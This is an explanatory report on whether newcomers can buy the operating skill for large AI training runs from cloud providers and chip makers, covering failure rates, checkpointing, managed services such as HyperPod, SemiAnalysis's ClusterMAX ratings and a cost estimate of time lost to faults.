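# Buying operating experience for large AI training runs from cloud providers and hardware vendors

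## What is operating experience, and why would anyone buy it?

Operating experience is the skill that people and organisations gain by running large AI training jobs. Training a large model takes chips, data, a written method, and staff who can keep hundreds or thousands of machines working on a single calculation for weeks. Most people who can do this learned it on the job, while someone paid for the machines. Cloud companies and chip makers also employ such people and sell their help to customers, so a newcomer can try to buy the skill instead of developing it.

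Whether a newcomer can buy operating experience matters for security as well as for its budget. The leading AI developers try to keep their training methods secret, and a rival or foreign state that stole one would still lack the experience of the people who use it. That protects the developers only as long as the thief can't buy the experience from a cloud provider or hardware vendor.

### How a large training run works

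A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, software feeds the model a batch of text and measures how badly it predicted each next piece, which is called the loss. The software then calculates a small correction to every parameter, applies it, and repeats this with the next batch. The arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips built to do many calculations at once. Each machine usually has eight.

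The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of moderate size in unusual detail. Upstage, a South Korean company, trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 60 machines. For most of the run, each batch held 13,440 stretches of text, 28 per GPU, each about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Each GPU calculated corrections to the model from its own 28 stretches, and the GPUs then combined their corrections over the network before the next batch could begin. At about 55 million tokens a batch, training on 19.7 trillion tokens took about 360,000 batches.

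In the combining step, no GPU can move on until the slowest has delivered its corrections, so one slow machine slows the other 59 and a dead one stops them all. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), which draws on eleven months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them, sums up the problem as "One bad node spoils the bunch" (a node is a machine). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes training methods that wait less. They go ahead once, say, 90% of the groups of machines have reported, and add the late corrections to the next batch. But Solar Open's 60 machines waited for one another, as machines in large runs usually do.

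Failures are frequent because there are so many parts. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. That is about one for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, a single GPU would run for more than five years between faults, but the mean time between failures (MTBF) for a job on 100,000 GPUs would be half an hour. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that carries data between GPUs, cites a similar estimate for network links alone. If each link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in under half an hour. Operators' counts vary widely with cluster size and with how they define a failure. *Mycroft* (2025) quotes one failure every 45 minutes from Microsoft and at least one a day from ByteDance.

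The standard protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state from which an interrupted run restarts. Lablup, which supplied the cluster-management software for Solar Open, describes the cluster's operation in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). During the main phase, the system saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours. After a stop, reloading took about half an hour, and the machines then had to redo the work done since the last save. A failure just before a save therefore meant losing more than two hours of work on each of 480 GPUs.

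### The recipe and the experience

The recipe for a model is the written or coded method for training it, including the architecture, data mix, settings, schedule and training code. Upstage has published much of the recipe for Solar Open. The batch size was 13,440, and the optimiser (the rule that turns corrections into changes to the model) was AdamW. The learning rate, which governs the size of each change, fell from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ after a warm-up of 2,000 steps. Machine-written text made up 10% of the data in the first phase and 64% in a later one. Another team could copy all of this into its own configuration files.

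What that team could not get from the files is which of 63 machines is slowing the job. Solar Open's cluster had 60 machines at work and 3 spare. Lablup went through 224 training sessions over 73 days and found that three machines accounted for more than half of all the occasions on which a machine sat out a session. At least two of the three were slow rather than broken. A slow machine need not produce an error code, and the cluster had no instrument that timed each training step, so the operators noticed the trouble only when one session ran slower than another. Their remedy was homely. They gave the suspect machine a small job of its own, so that the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, would find it occupied and pass it over. (Lablup warns that such exclusions mix confirmed faults with operators' hunches, so the count is partly a record of whom the operators distrusted.)

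Testing machines in advance can miss faults that are then hard to locate during training. *SCOUT* (2026), which proposes a method for locating faults, explains that because the machines work in step, when one is late, they all appear to be waiting. It adds that tests on an idle machine can miss defects that appear only under particular training inputs. *Guard* (2026) describes "grey nodes" that pass standard validation and then lag behind their peers in real work.

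Only operating experience that applies to other clusters can be sold. Knowing that machine 74 is slow is worthless elsewhere, but an operator can bring more general skills to a new cluster: the habit of suspecting a single machine when the whole job slows down, a sense of where to look first, and the willingness to remove a suspect machine even though it has passed its tests.

Much operating experience is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and trains some of its own, complains in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that published research reports "only show what worked" and leave out the late-night debugging and the sudden jumps in the loss. The playbook is an attempt to write these things down, so some tacit knowledge is merely unwritten. Some of it also becomes part of free software. Upstage had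 to work around several faults in PyTorch, the common training toolkit, when its B200 chips were new. PyTorch's maintainers have since fixed some of them, so the next team gets the fixes without having to learn about the faults.

### Four layers of experience

It helps to divide operating experience into four layers, because a customer can buy help with one and still be a beginner at another.

The bottom layer is building the cluster, which means choosing, wiring and configuring the machines, network and storage. Mistakes here can stay hidden until the cluster runs at full size. On the Solar Open cluster, the storage worked well in tests on two to four machines, but loading the data took more than eight hours when 60 machines loaded it at the same time. Small settings also matter. *Guard* found that the right processor setting could raise training speed by up to 15% with the same GPUs.

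Operators also have to keep the machines healthy. They must notice faults, remove the bad machine, replace it (ideally with a hot spare, a tested idle machine that can take over at once) and restart from the checkpoint. At Meta, automatic checks ran on every machine every five minutes, and Kokolis and colleagues say the aim was to never let the same bad machine crash a second job.

The third layer is making the training software fast on that particular cluster. Upstage began at 4,000 tokens per second on the B200s and reached 7,200 by tuning. These figures must be per GPU, or the run would have lasted decades. Without interruptions, 480 GPUs would have needed about 119 days to process the 19.7 trillion tokens at the lower speed and about 66 at the higher. Upstage had planned for three months, so it could not have kept to its schedule without the tuning. The code had been converting some numbers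 to a slower, more precise format and never converting them back, and correcting this oversight made training 13.7% faster. Regrouping the machines also helped, because a communication pattern that worked well on 16 of them had slowed down on 60.

The top level is judging the run itself, which means deciding whether an unstable loss will settle, whether the data contain a fault, and when to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. The machines can all be healthy and fast while the model learns badly. This happened to Hugging Face with a 3-billion-parameter model. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model had trained on a trillion tokens before the team traced its disappointing results to a bug in which chips sharing the work on each part of the model had all started from the same random seed, when each needed its own. The team restarted the run from the beginning. The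 playbook has a section on this choice, headed ["Fix and restart vs fix on the fly"]. Lablup's system monitored the hardware and restarted failed sessions, but it left it to the training software, and so in effect to Upstage, to deal with a diverging loss.

The layers overlap, so a software fault can look like a problem with the learning. Upstage had such a fault: its corrections grew unstable when one operation handled too many tokens at a time. Limiting the number of tokens fixed the instability and also sped up the run.

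### The learning curve

Economists and engineers have a standard description of how practice pays, the learning curve. In its usual form

cost = a · n^(−b)

where a is the cost of doing the task the first time, n is the number of times the organisation has now done it, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. If n doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). On an "80% curve" that factor is 0.8, so each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%, and b = −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32.

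Suppose the first run costs 100 in wasted machine time and repairs. On an 80% curve, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, the eighth 51 and the sixteenth 41. The cost per run falls by 49 over the first seven repetitions but by only 10 over the next eight. A newcomer who could skip the early runs would therefore avoid most of the extra cost, which is the commercial case for buying experience.

The 80% figure comes from aircraft manufacturing, where Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by 20% with each doubling of total output. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, pointed out that about three-quarters of the direct labour in airframes was assembly by hand, and that labour falls more slowly when machines set the pace. A training run is mostly machine time. The chips do not get faster with practice, although people get better at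 keeping them busy, so 80% is better used as an illustration than as an estimate. Argote and Epple (1990) add that organisations differ widely in how fast they learn, and that some show little or no learning.

It is also unclear what n should count. Meta's staff dealt with 419 interruptions in one run, while Lablup recorded 23 abnormal terminations on the Solar Open cluster in 55 days. Each company could claim one large run, but Meta's staff had seen far more problems in the second layer.

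Organisations also forget what they have learned as staff leave, routines lapse and equipment changes. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained in production depreciates rapidly, so an organisation's total past output overstates what it still knows. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archival records of American wartime shipyards and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports a similar argument from Kleiner and colleagues, who trace the supposed forgetting in aircraft manufacture to simpler causes. The rate is disputed, but even slow forgetting is a problem for a buyer whose hired experts leave when the run ends.

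### The sellers and the buyers

Three kinds of company sell operating experience, usually bundled with machines. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, offer managed training services, in which they run the cluster for the customer and detect and replace failed machines. Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPU clusters. Chip and equipment makers provide vendor engineering support, in which their engineers help build, tune or repair a customer's system. A project may use several suppliers. When Upstage developed its Solar Open model, SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Nvidia the hardware, VAST Data the storage and Lablup the cluster software.

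Buyers want different things. A start-up wants a trained model before its money runs out, and may not mind if its staff learn little about hardware. A government-backed national project wants a model that the country can call its own. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, presents Upstage's next model as a "Korean sovereign AI". Such a project usually also hopes to keep some of the skill in the country for the model after that. The third buyer, a state-backed actor that has stolen a leading developer's recipe, has the settings and the code but lacks the operating experience.

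For all three, the question is whether a buyer can purchase the early part of the learning curve. The older industrial evidence is suggestive but mixed. Argote and colleagues found that organisations that started production later began at a higher level of productivity, which suggests they had learned from earlier producers. Once they were running, though, they did not appear to benefit from what others continued to learn. This evidence does not come from paid transfers. A cloud provider's engineers may have handled thousands of faults, and the buyer's gain depends on how much of that experience is as useful to it as its own staff's experience would be.

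## What do clouds and chip vendors sell, and where does their skill come from?

Cloud companies and chip makers sell most of their operating experience as part of products, such as a cluster that works on the day of delivery or software that replaces broken machines. They also keep engineers on call for problems the products don't handle, but they seldom sell advice by the hour.

### One GPU failure, with and without an operator

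Suppose a team rents 64 bare machines, with 512 GPUs in total, and is training a model with its own software. One GPU loses its connection to the rest of its machine. The other 511 wait for its corrections, and after several minutes some of them report a timeout. Kokolis and colleagues explain that a network fault, a bug in the training code or a machine stuck loading data can also cause a timeout, and that the GPU reporting it may be working properly.

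When a job fails, someone has to find the faulty machine. GPUs write error codes to a log, but on the larger of Meta's two clusters the expected code was missing in 57% of the cases where a GPU had become unreachable. Meta therefore runs overlapping checks, so that one may catch what another misses. A team without such checks may restart the job on the same 64 machines, only for it to fail again.

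Next the team needs another machine. On a bare rental, it may have to open a support ticket and wait for a "cold" spare, which the provider has to repair or fetch first. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), from the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the usual wait at hours or days. A careful team avoids the wait by paying for an idle machine of its own. Once the replacement is in place, the software takes 10 to 15 minutes to start up, and the GPUs redo whatever they had done since the last checkpoint.

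A renter can automate all of this. Modal (2025), which runs its customers' programs on GPUs rented from other clouds, tests each type of machine before choosing it, checks every machine as it starts and keeps checking it while it runs. But a newcomer lacks the practice of Modal, which has well over 20,000 GPUs running at a time and has started more than four million cloud machines in a couple of years.

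On a managed cluster, software may handle the same failure without waking anyone. Monitoring software detects the lost GPU and stops the scheduler from sending the machine more work. A hot spare joins the job, which restarts from its last checkpoint. When Nanos and colleagues simulated hardware faults on HyperPod, Amazon's managed training service, it identified them in under two minutes and had a healthy machine in place in under 20. In their cost estimates, they assume that a well-run cloud needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and another 15 to replace the machine, and that a weaker one needs an hour for each.

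The customer's own code still has to save and reload the training state correctly. Kokolis and colleagues call Meta's system a "cooperative recovery strategy" because the cluster finds a healthy machine and the training program has to resume the run on it.

### What HyperPod covers

HyperPod does most of the work of building a cluster and keeping it healthy. It helps less with making the software fast, and least with judging how the training run is going.

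Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out machines already wired together through a service called SageMaker HyperPod. The customer chooses how many machines to rent and whether to use Slurm or Kubernetes, two common systems for assigning work to them. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod features*, the service regularly tests the chips and the network and deals with defective machines automatically. It also splits a model across the chips and includes tested configurations for training public models such as Llama and DeepSeek. AWS says these configurations save weeks of trying out settings.

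To help customers judge a run, Amazon mostly supplies monitoring tools. AWS's *Using the HyperPod training operator* describes software that detects jumps in the loss and drops in speed, and can restart a job according to rules the customer has written. The customer therefore has to know which jumps matter. An experienced team will ignore many of them, while a beginner who sets the threshold too low will keep interrupting a healthy run.

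Amazon comes closest to selling judgement with Nova Forge, a programme built on Nova, its own model family. Customers start from a partly trained Nova model, inheriting every decision Amazon made in training it that far, and mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected. The result is still a version of Nova, so the programme is of little use to a team that wants to train a different design from scratch.

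### Recovery without a checkpoint

Amazon has shortened recovery in two steps. In September 2025 it released managed tiered checkpointing, which keeps frequent checkpoints in the machines' ordinary memory and only occasional ones in permanent storage (AWS, *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, 2025).

The customer sets how often the system saves and how long it keeps each copy. In December 2025 Amazon added "checkpointless" training, which usually avoids reloading a saved copy.

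The method works because large runs usually train several copies of the model at once, each split among the GPUs of one group of machines. The groups combine their corrections after every batch, so the copies stay identical. When a machine fails, a machine in another group still holds the same piece of the model. A spare machine copies that piece directly from the working GPU over the network, and training resumes with almost no work to redo.

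Checkpointless training uses more memory because it needs a second copy of the optimiser's records. These records take up more room than the model itself, so training software often saves space by splitting them across all the GPUs, with only one copy of each. If a GPU fails, the records it held are lost. Nanos and colleagues quote Amazon's own estimate that the second copy takes about as much memory as one checkpoint.

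A model the size of Solar Open has 102 billion parameters. At a typical 12 bytes of records for each, the records take up about 1.2 trillion bytes. Spread over 480 GPUs, they use 2.5 gigabytes on each, which is little on a B200 with about 180 gigabytes. On 64 GPUs, they would use 19 gigabytes on each. Teams tend to fill the memory they have, so they may have to make room by giving each GPU less data at a time or dividing the model differently, and either can slow the run. Nanos and colleagues assume, rather than measure, a 5% slowdown in their cost estimates.

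A second copy of the model also doesn't help if a fault in the data spoils the model, because every copy is spoiled too. The team then needs an old checkpoint to go back to. AWS's sales page, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, advertises "No checkpoints. No restarts.", but a team that took this literally would have no checkpoint to go back to.

In its launch statement, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025), AWS promised that customers training popular public models would not have to change their code, and that those training their own designs would need only "minimal modifications". But Nanos and colleagues found in April 2026 that the feature worked only under Kubernetes and only with NeMo Megatron, Nvidia's training toolkit. A team that has written its own training code would have to move it to that toolkit before using checkpointless training.

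### How good are Amazon's numbers?

Amazon's two main claims for checkpointless training are 95% goodput on clusters with thousands of chips and recovery in under two minutes. The sales page gives the goodput as "up to 95%" in one place and "over 95%" in another, so it is unclear whether 95% is the best result or the least a customer should expect. The page also doesn't describe the training job the figure is based on.

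In an outside test, Nanos and colleagues ran a simple training job on four machines with Nvidia H200 chips and confirmed Amazon's recovery time of 1 minute 45 seconds, against the 15 minutes Amazon gives for an ordinary restart. The test shows that the mechanism works on about 32 GPUs, but it is weaker evidence for a cluster of thousands, because some steps get slower as machines are added. Kokolis and colleagues give the example of setting up the connections between GPUs. However, Nanos and colleagues report that Amazon has used the method on more than 1,000 GPUs for its own models.

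The two claims also leave most of the lost time unexplained. Nanos and colleagues assume that GPUs at a good provider fail about once in 25,000 hours of use, which would stop a job on 4,096 GPUs every six hours. If each stop lasted 1 minute 45 seconds, failures would take up only 0.5% of the time. Goodput of 95% means that 5% is lost, ten times as much, so most of the loss must come from something else, perhaps faults that the fast method can't handle. If each stop lasted 15 minutes, the loss would be about 4%, plus the time the GPUs spent redoing work.

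Goodput also measures time but not speed, so a job slowed by 5% for lack of memory could have 95% goodput while doing only about 90% of the work the same machines could have done.

Customers can get fast recovery outside Amazon too. TorchFT, a free tool from the PyTorch project, lets the healthy groups keep training while a broken one recovers. In early tests by Nanos and colleagues, it slowed training by more than 10%. The batch size can also change from step to step as groups drop out and rejoin, which may affect learning. TorchPass, which the company Clockwork licenses to customers, moves the work of a failing machine to an idle one. The customer has to keep idle machines ready, but Nanos and colleagues found no loss of speed on eight machines. They still describe this kind of training as a "secret sauce" of leading developers and of those willing to pay for a licence.

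### Other clouds and the chip makers

Google, Microsoft and Oracle also rent out managed clusters. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* presents reliability as a main reason to choose one provider over another. Nanos and colleagues find that hyperscalers generally run their data centres well and keep hot spares, but often leave customers with a slow network. Users of Amazon's own network technology told them that it could take several engineers weeks or months to make it as fast as the standard alternatives. A customer can therefore buy excellent machine repair from a hyperscaler and still need skilled people to make training fast.

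The better neoclouds deliver more of that speed on the first day. In *Nebius*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried the managed service of Nebius, a neocloud whose technology grew out of the Russian internet company Yandex. The cluster came with its drivers installed, and both the network and a test training job ran at the expected speed. CoreWeave, the neocloud that SemiAnalysis has rated highest since 2025, has built its own tools to find slow machines and test new ones. Crusoe and Together sell similar clusters but were rated lower in their most recent published assessments.

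Middling neoclouds offer customers less. Nanos and colleagues report that these providers usually leave customers to set up monitoring and health checks, and tend to rely on the server maker for repairs. The repair experience their customers pay for is therefore often the server maker's.

Chip makers sell a different kind of skill. Nvidia publishes reference designs, which specify how to combine its chips, machines and network, and it certifies clouds that meet its standards. It also writes the diagnostic tests that many clouds' health checks depend on, and its engineers help large customers with difficult faults. Nanos and colleagues note that clouds that follow Nvidia's design still differ in speed on the same work, especially where GPUs exchange a lot of data.

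Tested software helps only with the hardware combinations it was tested on. Core42, a cloud company from the United Arab Emirates, gave SemiAnalysis a cluster with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and network cards from Broadcom. AMD had built nearly all its ready-made software packages for its own network cards, so the reviewers had to fetch drivers by hand and rebuild the packages from scratch. Customers want engineers they can call about problems like this, and Core42's engineers helped the reviewers throughout.

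| Offer | Building the cluster | Keeping machines healthy | Making training fast | Judging the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon HyperPod | Amazon | Amazon, automatically | Tested settings for public models; customer tunes the rest | Customer, with Amazon's alarms and dashboards |
| Strong neocloud | Provider | Provider, with spares and engineers on call | Fast network on delivery; customer tunes the model | Customer |
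| Middling neocloud | Provider, with gaps | Largely customer | Customer | Customer |
| Chip maker | Reference designs and certification | Diagnostic tests and help with hard faults | Software libraries and engineers' help | Customer |

### What the ClusterMAX ratings test

The most detailed public comparison of these services is ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating system. Its reviewers rent or borrow a small cluster, test it and interview customers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) lists ten criteria: security, lifecycle (how easily a customer can start, expand and leave), orchestration (the scheduling software), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. For reliability, the reviewers look for checks that run in the background and harder weekly tests on idle machines.

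A provider can earn Platinum, Gold, Silver or Bronze. The ratings are relative, so a provider that doesn't improve can drop a tier when others do. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists one provider at Platinum, five at Gold, twelve at Silver and nineteen at Bronze in November 2025. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) covered 77 providers in September 2026 and gave only 19 of them a medal. CoreWeave and Nebius had Platinum, and Google and Oracle had Gold. Microsoft's Azure had dropped from Gold to Silver, and Crusoe from Gold to Bronze.

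Providers differ widely on simple tests. In 2025 the best clouds installed PyTorch in about 3 seconds, the median one took 8.5, and one Bronze provider took 41. Downloading a standard 22-gigabyte software package took under 10 seconds at CoreWeave and more than four minutes at many Bronze providers. The reviewers treat these delays, which matter little in themselves, as signs of careless set-up, and argue that a cloud that fails such tests will almost certainly fail at a training run of several weeks.

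That inference is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it directly. Each test lasts about five days, and the reviewers admit that they cannot measure reliability at scale over time. If each of 32 GPUs fails once every 25,000 hours on average, the chance of any failure in five days is only about one in seven, so the reviewers cause faults on purpose. At Ori, a cloud with sites in London and Dallas, a simulated hardware failure triggered no alert and no replacement in 18 hours. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia machines at Nebius flagged a fault at once and restored the affected server without human help in 8 hours and 40 minutes. Other racks of the same type needed people to step in.

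Customer interviews give a rough idea of long-term failure rates. Some customers of Gold and Silver clouds, with 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs, told SemiAnalysis they had five or more failures a day for extended periods. That is less than 10,000 GPU-hours per failure, compared with about 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 run. Nebius has described an example cluster with about 26,000 GPU-hours per failure. It has also advertised a 3,000-GPU cluster that ran for 56.6 hours without interruption, but SemiAnalysis objected that this figure was cherry-picked, since any operator can find a good couple of days in its records.

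There are other reasons to treat SemiAnalysis's ratings with caution. The firm sent providers its criteria in August 2025, before testing, and some that had never installed Slurm did so about a week before handing over a cluster. The reviewers marked down those that caused long delays. Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, which held a Gold rating until SemiAnalysis moved it to "Unavailable" in 2026. The ratings are still useful to a buyer, because the choice of provider can change the full cost of a large run by an estimated 5 to 15%.

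### What the contract covers

Cloud contracts usually promise a certain level of machine availability and a response to support requests. SemiAnalysis considers it reasonable to expect 99.9% availability for a single machine, 99% for a rack, and a support response within 15 minutes at any hour.

A 99.9% availability guarantee gives a large training job limited protection, because it allows each machine 43 minutes of downtime a month. If a job needs 64 machines at once, has no spares, and the machines fail independently, at least one will be down about 6% of the time, rising to 40% with 512 machines. The provider could meet its guarantee on every machine while the customer's job was stopped for much of the month. Hot spares and quick replacement are therefore worth more to the customer than another decimal place in the availability figure, but Nanos and colleagues found that middling neoclouds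 generally don't guarantee a spare.

Some terms are much weaker. Nanos and colleagues point out that a provider promising 95% availability can leave a cluster down 5% of the time without responding or giving a refund. SemiAnalysis has also found clouds that charge for GPU hours while the machines are broken.

Support from the provider's staff may cost extra. Amazon charges a percentage of the customer's whole bill, starting at 10% and falling to 3% as spending rises, and responds faster at higher levels of service. The best neoclouds usually include support in the price and let customers talk to engineers directly. In either case, the provider is generally responsible only for the machines, the network and its own software. The customer is responsible for the training code, the data and the decision whether to continue, and pays for the GPUs even if the finished model is poor.

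### Where the sellers learned it

Some sellers learned by training their own models. Amazon developed checkpointless training for its Nova models, as Nanos and colleagues report, and then offered it to customers. Nebius has an in-house AI team that works on the company's clusters, so its engineers hear complaints from colleagues before customers complain.

Others learned mainly from their customers. CoreWeave claims in a September 2026 press release to serve nine of the ten leading developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. If so, its engineers have seen faults from nearly the whole industry, which no single developer has. The company began mining cryptocurrency in 2017 and became a cloud in 2020. Mining would have taught it about power and cooling, but little about keeping thousands of GPUs synchronized. Patel says of data centre builders that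 want to become clouds, "They suck at that", which suggests that skill at one layer does not bring skill at the next.

Owning the machines for a long time is an advantage in itself. Meta looked for machines that pass the usual checks but repeatedly cause jobs to fail, which Kokolis and colleagues call "lemon nodes". The company identified 40 of them across its two clusters using 28 days of records on faults, repairs and failed jobs. Removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. Researchers had been excluding machines by hand, but their choices correlated poorly with actual failures.

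A team that rents a cluster for three months would spend a third of that time collecting such records. The cloud company already has them and keeps them when customers change. So when the company learns that a particular machine is slow, that machine's next tenant benefits without having to ask.

Nvidia learns by helping customers solve their hardest problems. While setting up its larger cluster, Meta lost as much as 50 to 75% of its network capacity to faulty links. Kokolis and colleagues thank Nvidia's teams in Israel for helping to track down failures and slow connections, and Nvidia generally for work that led to new health checks. This work improved Meta's cluster and gave Nvidia's engineers experience of how their network behaves with 16,000 GPUs attached.

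### How one customer's lessons reach its rivals

Lessons like these spread most easily once someone turns them into a product. Kokolis and colleagues also thank the Israeli teams for "delivering features that enabled better cluster management". They don't name the features or say who else received them, so we can't trace a particular fix from Meta to a competitor. But Nvidia sells much the same hardware and software to everyone, and would have little reason to keep a general fix for one customer. Its engineers have reportedly helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek as well.

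Skill is easier to trace when it spreads through free software. Nebius publishes Soperator, its system for running Slurm on Kubernetes, and FPT Smart Cloud, a provider in Vietnam, uses it. SemiAnalysis found FPT's cluster well configured, but the storage was slow, and the network isolated customers so poorly that the reviewers could see every other customer on it. By using Soperator, FPT had gained only the part of Nebius's skill that was built into the software.

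SemiAnalysis's cloud ratings also spread experience from one company to another. The firm bases its published expectations on interviews with cloud customers and encourages providers to build to those expectations. Several providers learned of serious security faults only when the reviewers wrote to them, and then fixed the faults. CoreWeave says that SemiAnalysis uses CoreWeave's clusters as an example when explaining to weaker clouds what they should aim for.

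Confidentiality terms protect a customer's training recipe well but its operating experience poorly. Large contracts are rarely public, but such terms typically cover the customer's data, code and finished model. An engineer who has traced one customer's stalled job to a faulty network setting will still check that setting first when another customer's job stalls. A large developer could insist on engineers who work for nobody else, but it would then miss out on what those engineers might have learned from other customers.

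Amazon says that its HyperPod software automatically collects combined, anonymous figures on how jobs and machines are running, to keep the service available, and that nobody reviews the training work itself. From these figures, Amazon could learn that a certain type of machine tends to hang, but not which learning rate a customer chose or why the customer went back to an earlier checkpoint. A cloud therefore learns a lot from its customers about keeping machines healthy, but rather little about judging a training run. Amazon and Google have learned to judge runs by training their own models, and they compete with some of the customers who would like to buy that skill.

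Contract terms also depend on how well the cloud can isolate customers from one another. FPT and Ori had both set up this isolation incorrectly in their networks. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* quotes Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, as saying that some "top" neoclouds lack a basic understanding of how to isolate customers. He had found only one whose safeguards were strong enough to consider for Databricks' customers.

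A managed service can also keep passing lessons to customers after they sign up, an advantage that the late starters studied by Argote and colleagues seem to have lacked. A cloud that updates its software every month gives customers the newest lessons for as long as they rent.

The flow of operating experience could shrink if leading developers ran more of their own clusters, as Patel says they are starting to do. Their own staff, rather than a cloud company's, would then learn from the faults. But they would still need Nvidia's help with its chips, and Nvidia has money at stake in the clouds that serve everyone else. It invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius in March. It also has a $6.3 billion agreement under which it can buy computing capacity that CoreWeave has not sold. So when its engineers find a better way to keep a cluster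 running, Nvidia has good reason to share it with those clouds.

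## How much computing time does a skilled operator save?

The saving depends mostly on the size of the job. On a 64-GPU job, a good operator saves customers less than 1% of the computing time they pay for. The saving is closer to 8% on 1,000 GPUs and could be 20% or more on 4,000. These figures come from a simple formula and assumed inputs, which can be compared with records from Meta and ByteDance.

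### What one fault costs

If a job restarts from checkpoints and has hot spares ready, each fault loses the time needed to detect it, restart the job, and repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. Faults are equally likely at any point between checkpoints, so the repeated work averages half the interval. With hourly checkpoints, 15 minutes to detect a fault and 10 minutes to restart, 55 minutes are lost per fault on average.

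If a GPU runs for M hours between faults on average, a job on N of them stops every M/N hours. The share of time lost is the cost of a fault divided by the time between faults:

share lost = (d + c/2 + r) ÷ (M/N)

where d is the detection time, c the checkpoint interval and r the restart time. The time needed to repair the broken machine does not appear, because a hot spare takes its place. Without a spare, the wait for a repair has to go into the brackets as well.

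Doubling the number of GPUs doubles the share of time lost. It also doubles the number of GPUs idle during that time, so the GPU-hours wasted per day quadruple.

### A strong and a weak operator

In the cost estimates by Nanos and colleagues, a strong operator runs for 25,000 GPU-hours between faults, detects a fault in 15 minutes and restarts in 10. A weak operator runs for 15,000 GPU-hours between faults, takes an hour to detect one and needs 15 minutes to restart. Hourly checkpoints are a reasonable starting assumption, since Kokolis and colleagues found them typical of larger jobs on Meta's research clusters.

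On 1,024 GPUs, the strong operator's job stops about once a day and loses 55 minutes. The weak operator's job stops every 14.6 hours and loses 105 minutes. On 4,096 GPUs, both jobs stop four times as often.

| Job size and checkpoint interval | Lost with strong operator | Lost with weak operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPUs, every hour | 4% | 12% |
| 1,024 GPUs, every 10 minutes | 2% | 9% |
| 4,096 GPUs, every hour | 15% | 48% |
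| 4,096 GPUs, every 10 minutes | 8% | 36% |

The weak operator's slow detection and frequent faults contribute about equally to its lost computing time. Cutting its detection time to 15 minutes would reduce the loss from 48% to 27%, while matching the strong operator's fault rate would instead reduce it to 29%. Restarting five minutes faster would save only two or three percentage points.

The formula is rough when losses are this high, because it assumes that faults keep arriving at the same rate while the job is stopped. If machines never failed while they waited, the weak operator would lose 36% of the time on 4,096 GPUs and the strong one 14%. Kokolis and colleagues use almost the same formula, but only where the time lost to a fault is far shorter than the time between faults. The weak operator does not meet that condition, since it loses an hour and three-quarters in every three hours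 and 40 minutes.

Even so, the strong operator could save millions of dollars on a large job. A job that would need 30 days on 4,096 GPUs without failures would take about 35 days with the strong operator and 47 to 57 days with the weak one, depending on which version of the calculation is right. At $4 per GPU-hour, the price that Nanos and colleagues assume, the extra 12 to 22 days would cost between $5 million and $9 million. On 1,024 GPUs, a job of the same length would finish three days later with the weak operator and cost about $300,000 more.

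The customer controls one of the inputs, the checkpoint interval, but saving more often helps only if each save is quick. On Meta's research clusters, a save could hold up the job for about five minutes, so saving every ten minutes would have wasted a third of the time. Kokolis and colleagues give a standard rule that the best interval is the square root of (2 × saving time × time between faults). With five-minute saves and a fault every 6.1 hours, the best interval is about an hour. If a save holds up training for only ten seconds, the best interval falls to 11 minutes. A customer who wants ten-minute checkpoints therefore needs software that copies the training state in the background.

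Detecting faults is largely up to the operator. With ten-minute checkpoints, the weak operator's customer loses 80 minutes per fault, 60 of them waiting for someone to find it. An attentive customer could notice the fault sooner by watching for timeouts, which usually come after about ten minutes, but finding the broken machine would still take the operating experience that the customer was hoping to buy.

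### How realistic are the inputs?

The assumed fault rates are the weakest part of the comparison. Meta's two research clusters had the same basic design, yet the larger one had almost three times the failure rate of the smaller. Kokolis and colleagues report figures equivalent to about 30,000 GPU-hours per failure on the larger cluster and 82,000 on the smaller, and suggest that the larger cluster's jobs may have worked its GPUs harder.

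The failure rate on the larger cluster also varied within a year, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand machine-days, or from about one failure every 77,000 GPU-hours to one every 11,000. A customer who rented the cluster in its worst month would have rated Meta below Nanos and colleagues' weak operator. A careful operator may also record more failures, because each new health check tends to reveal previously unnoticed faults.

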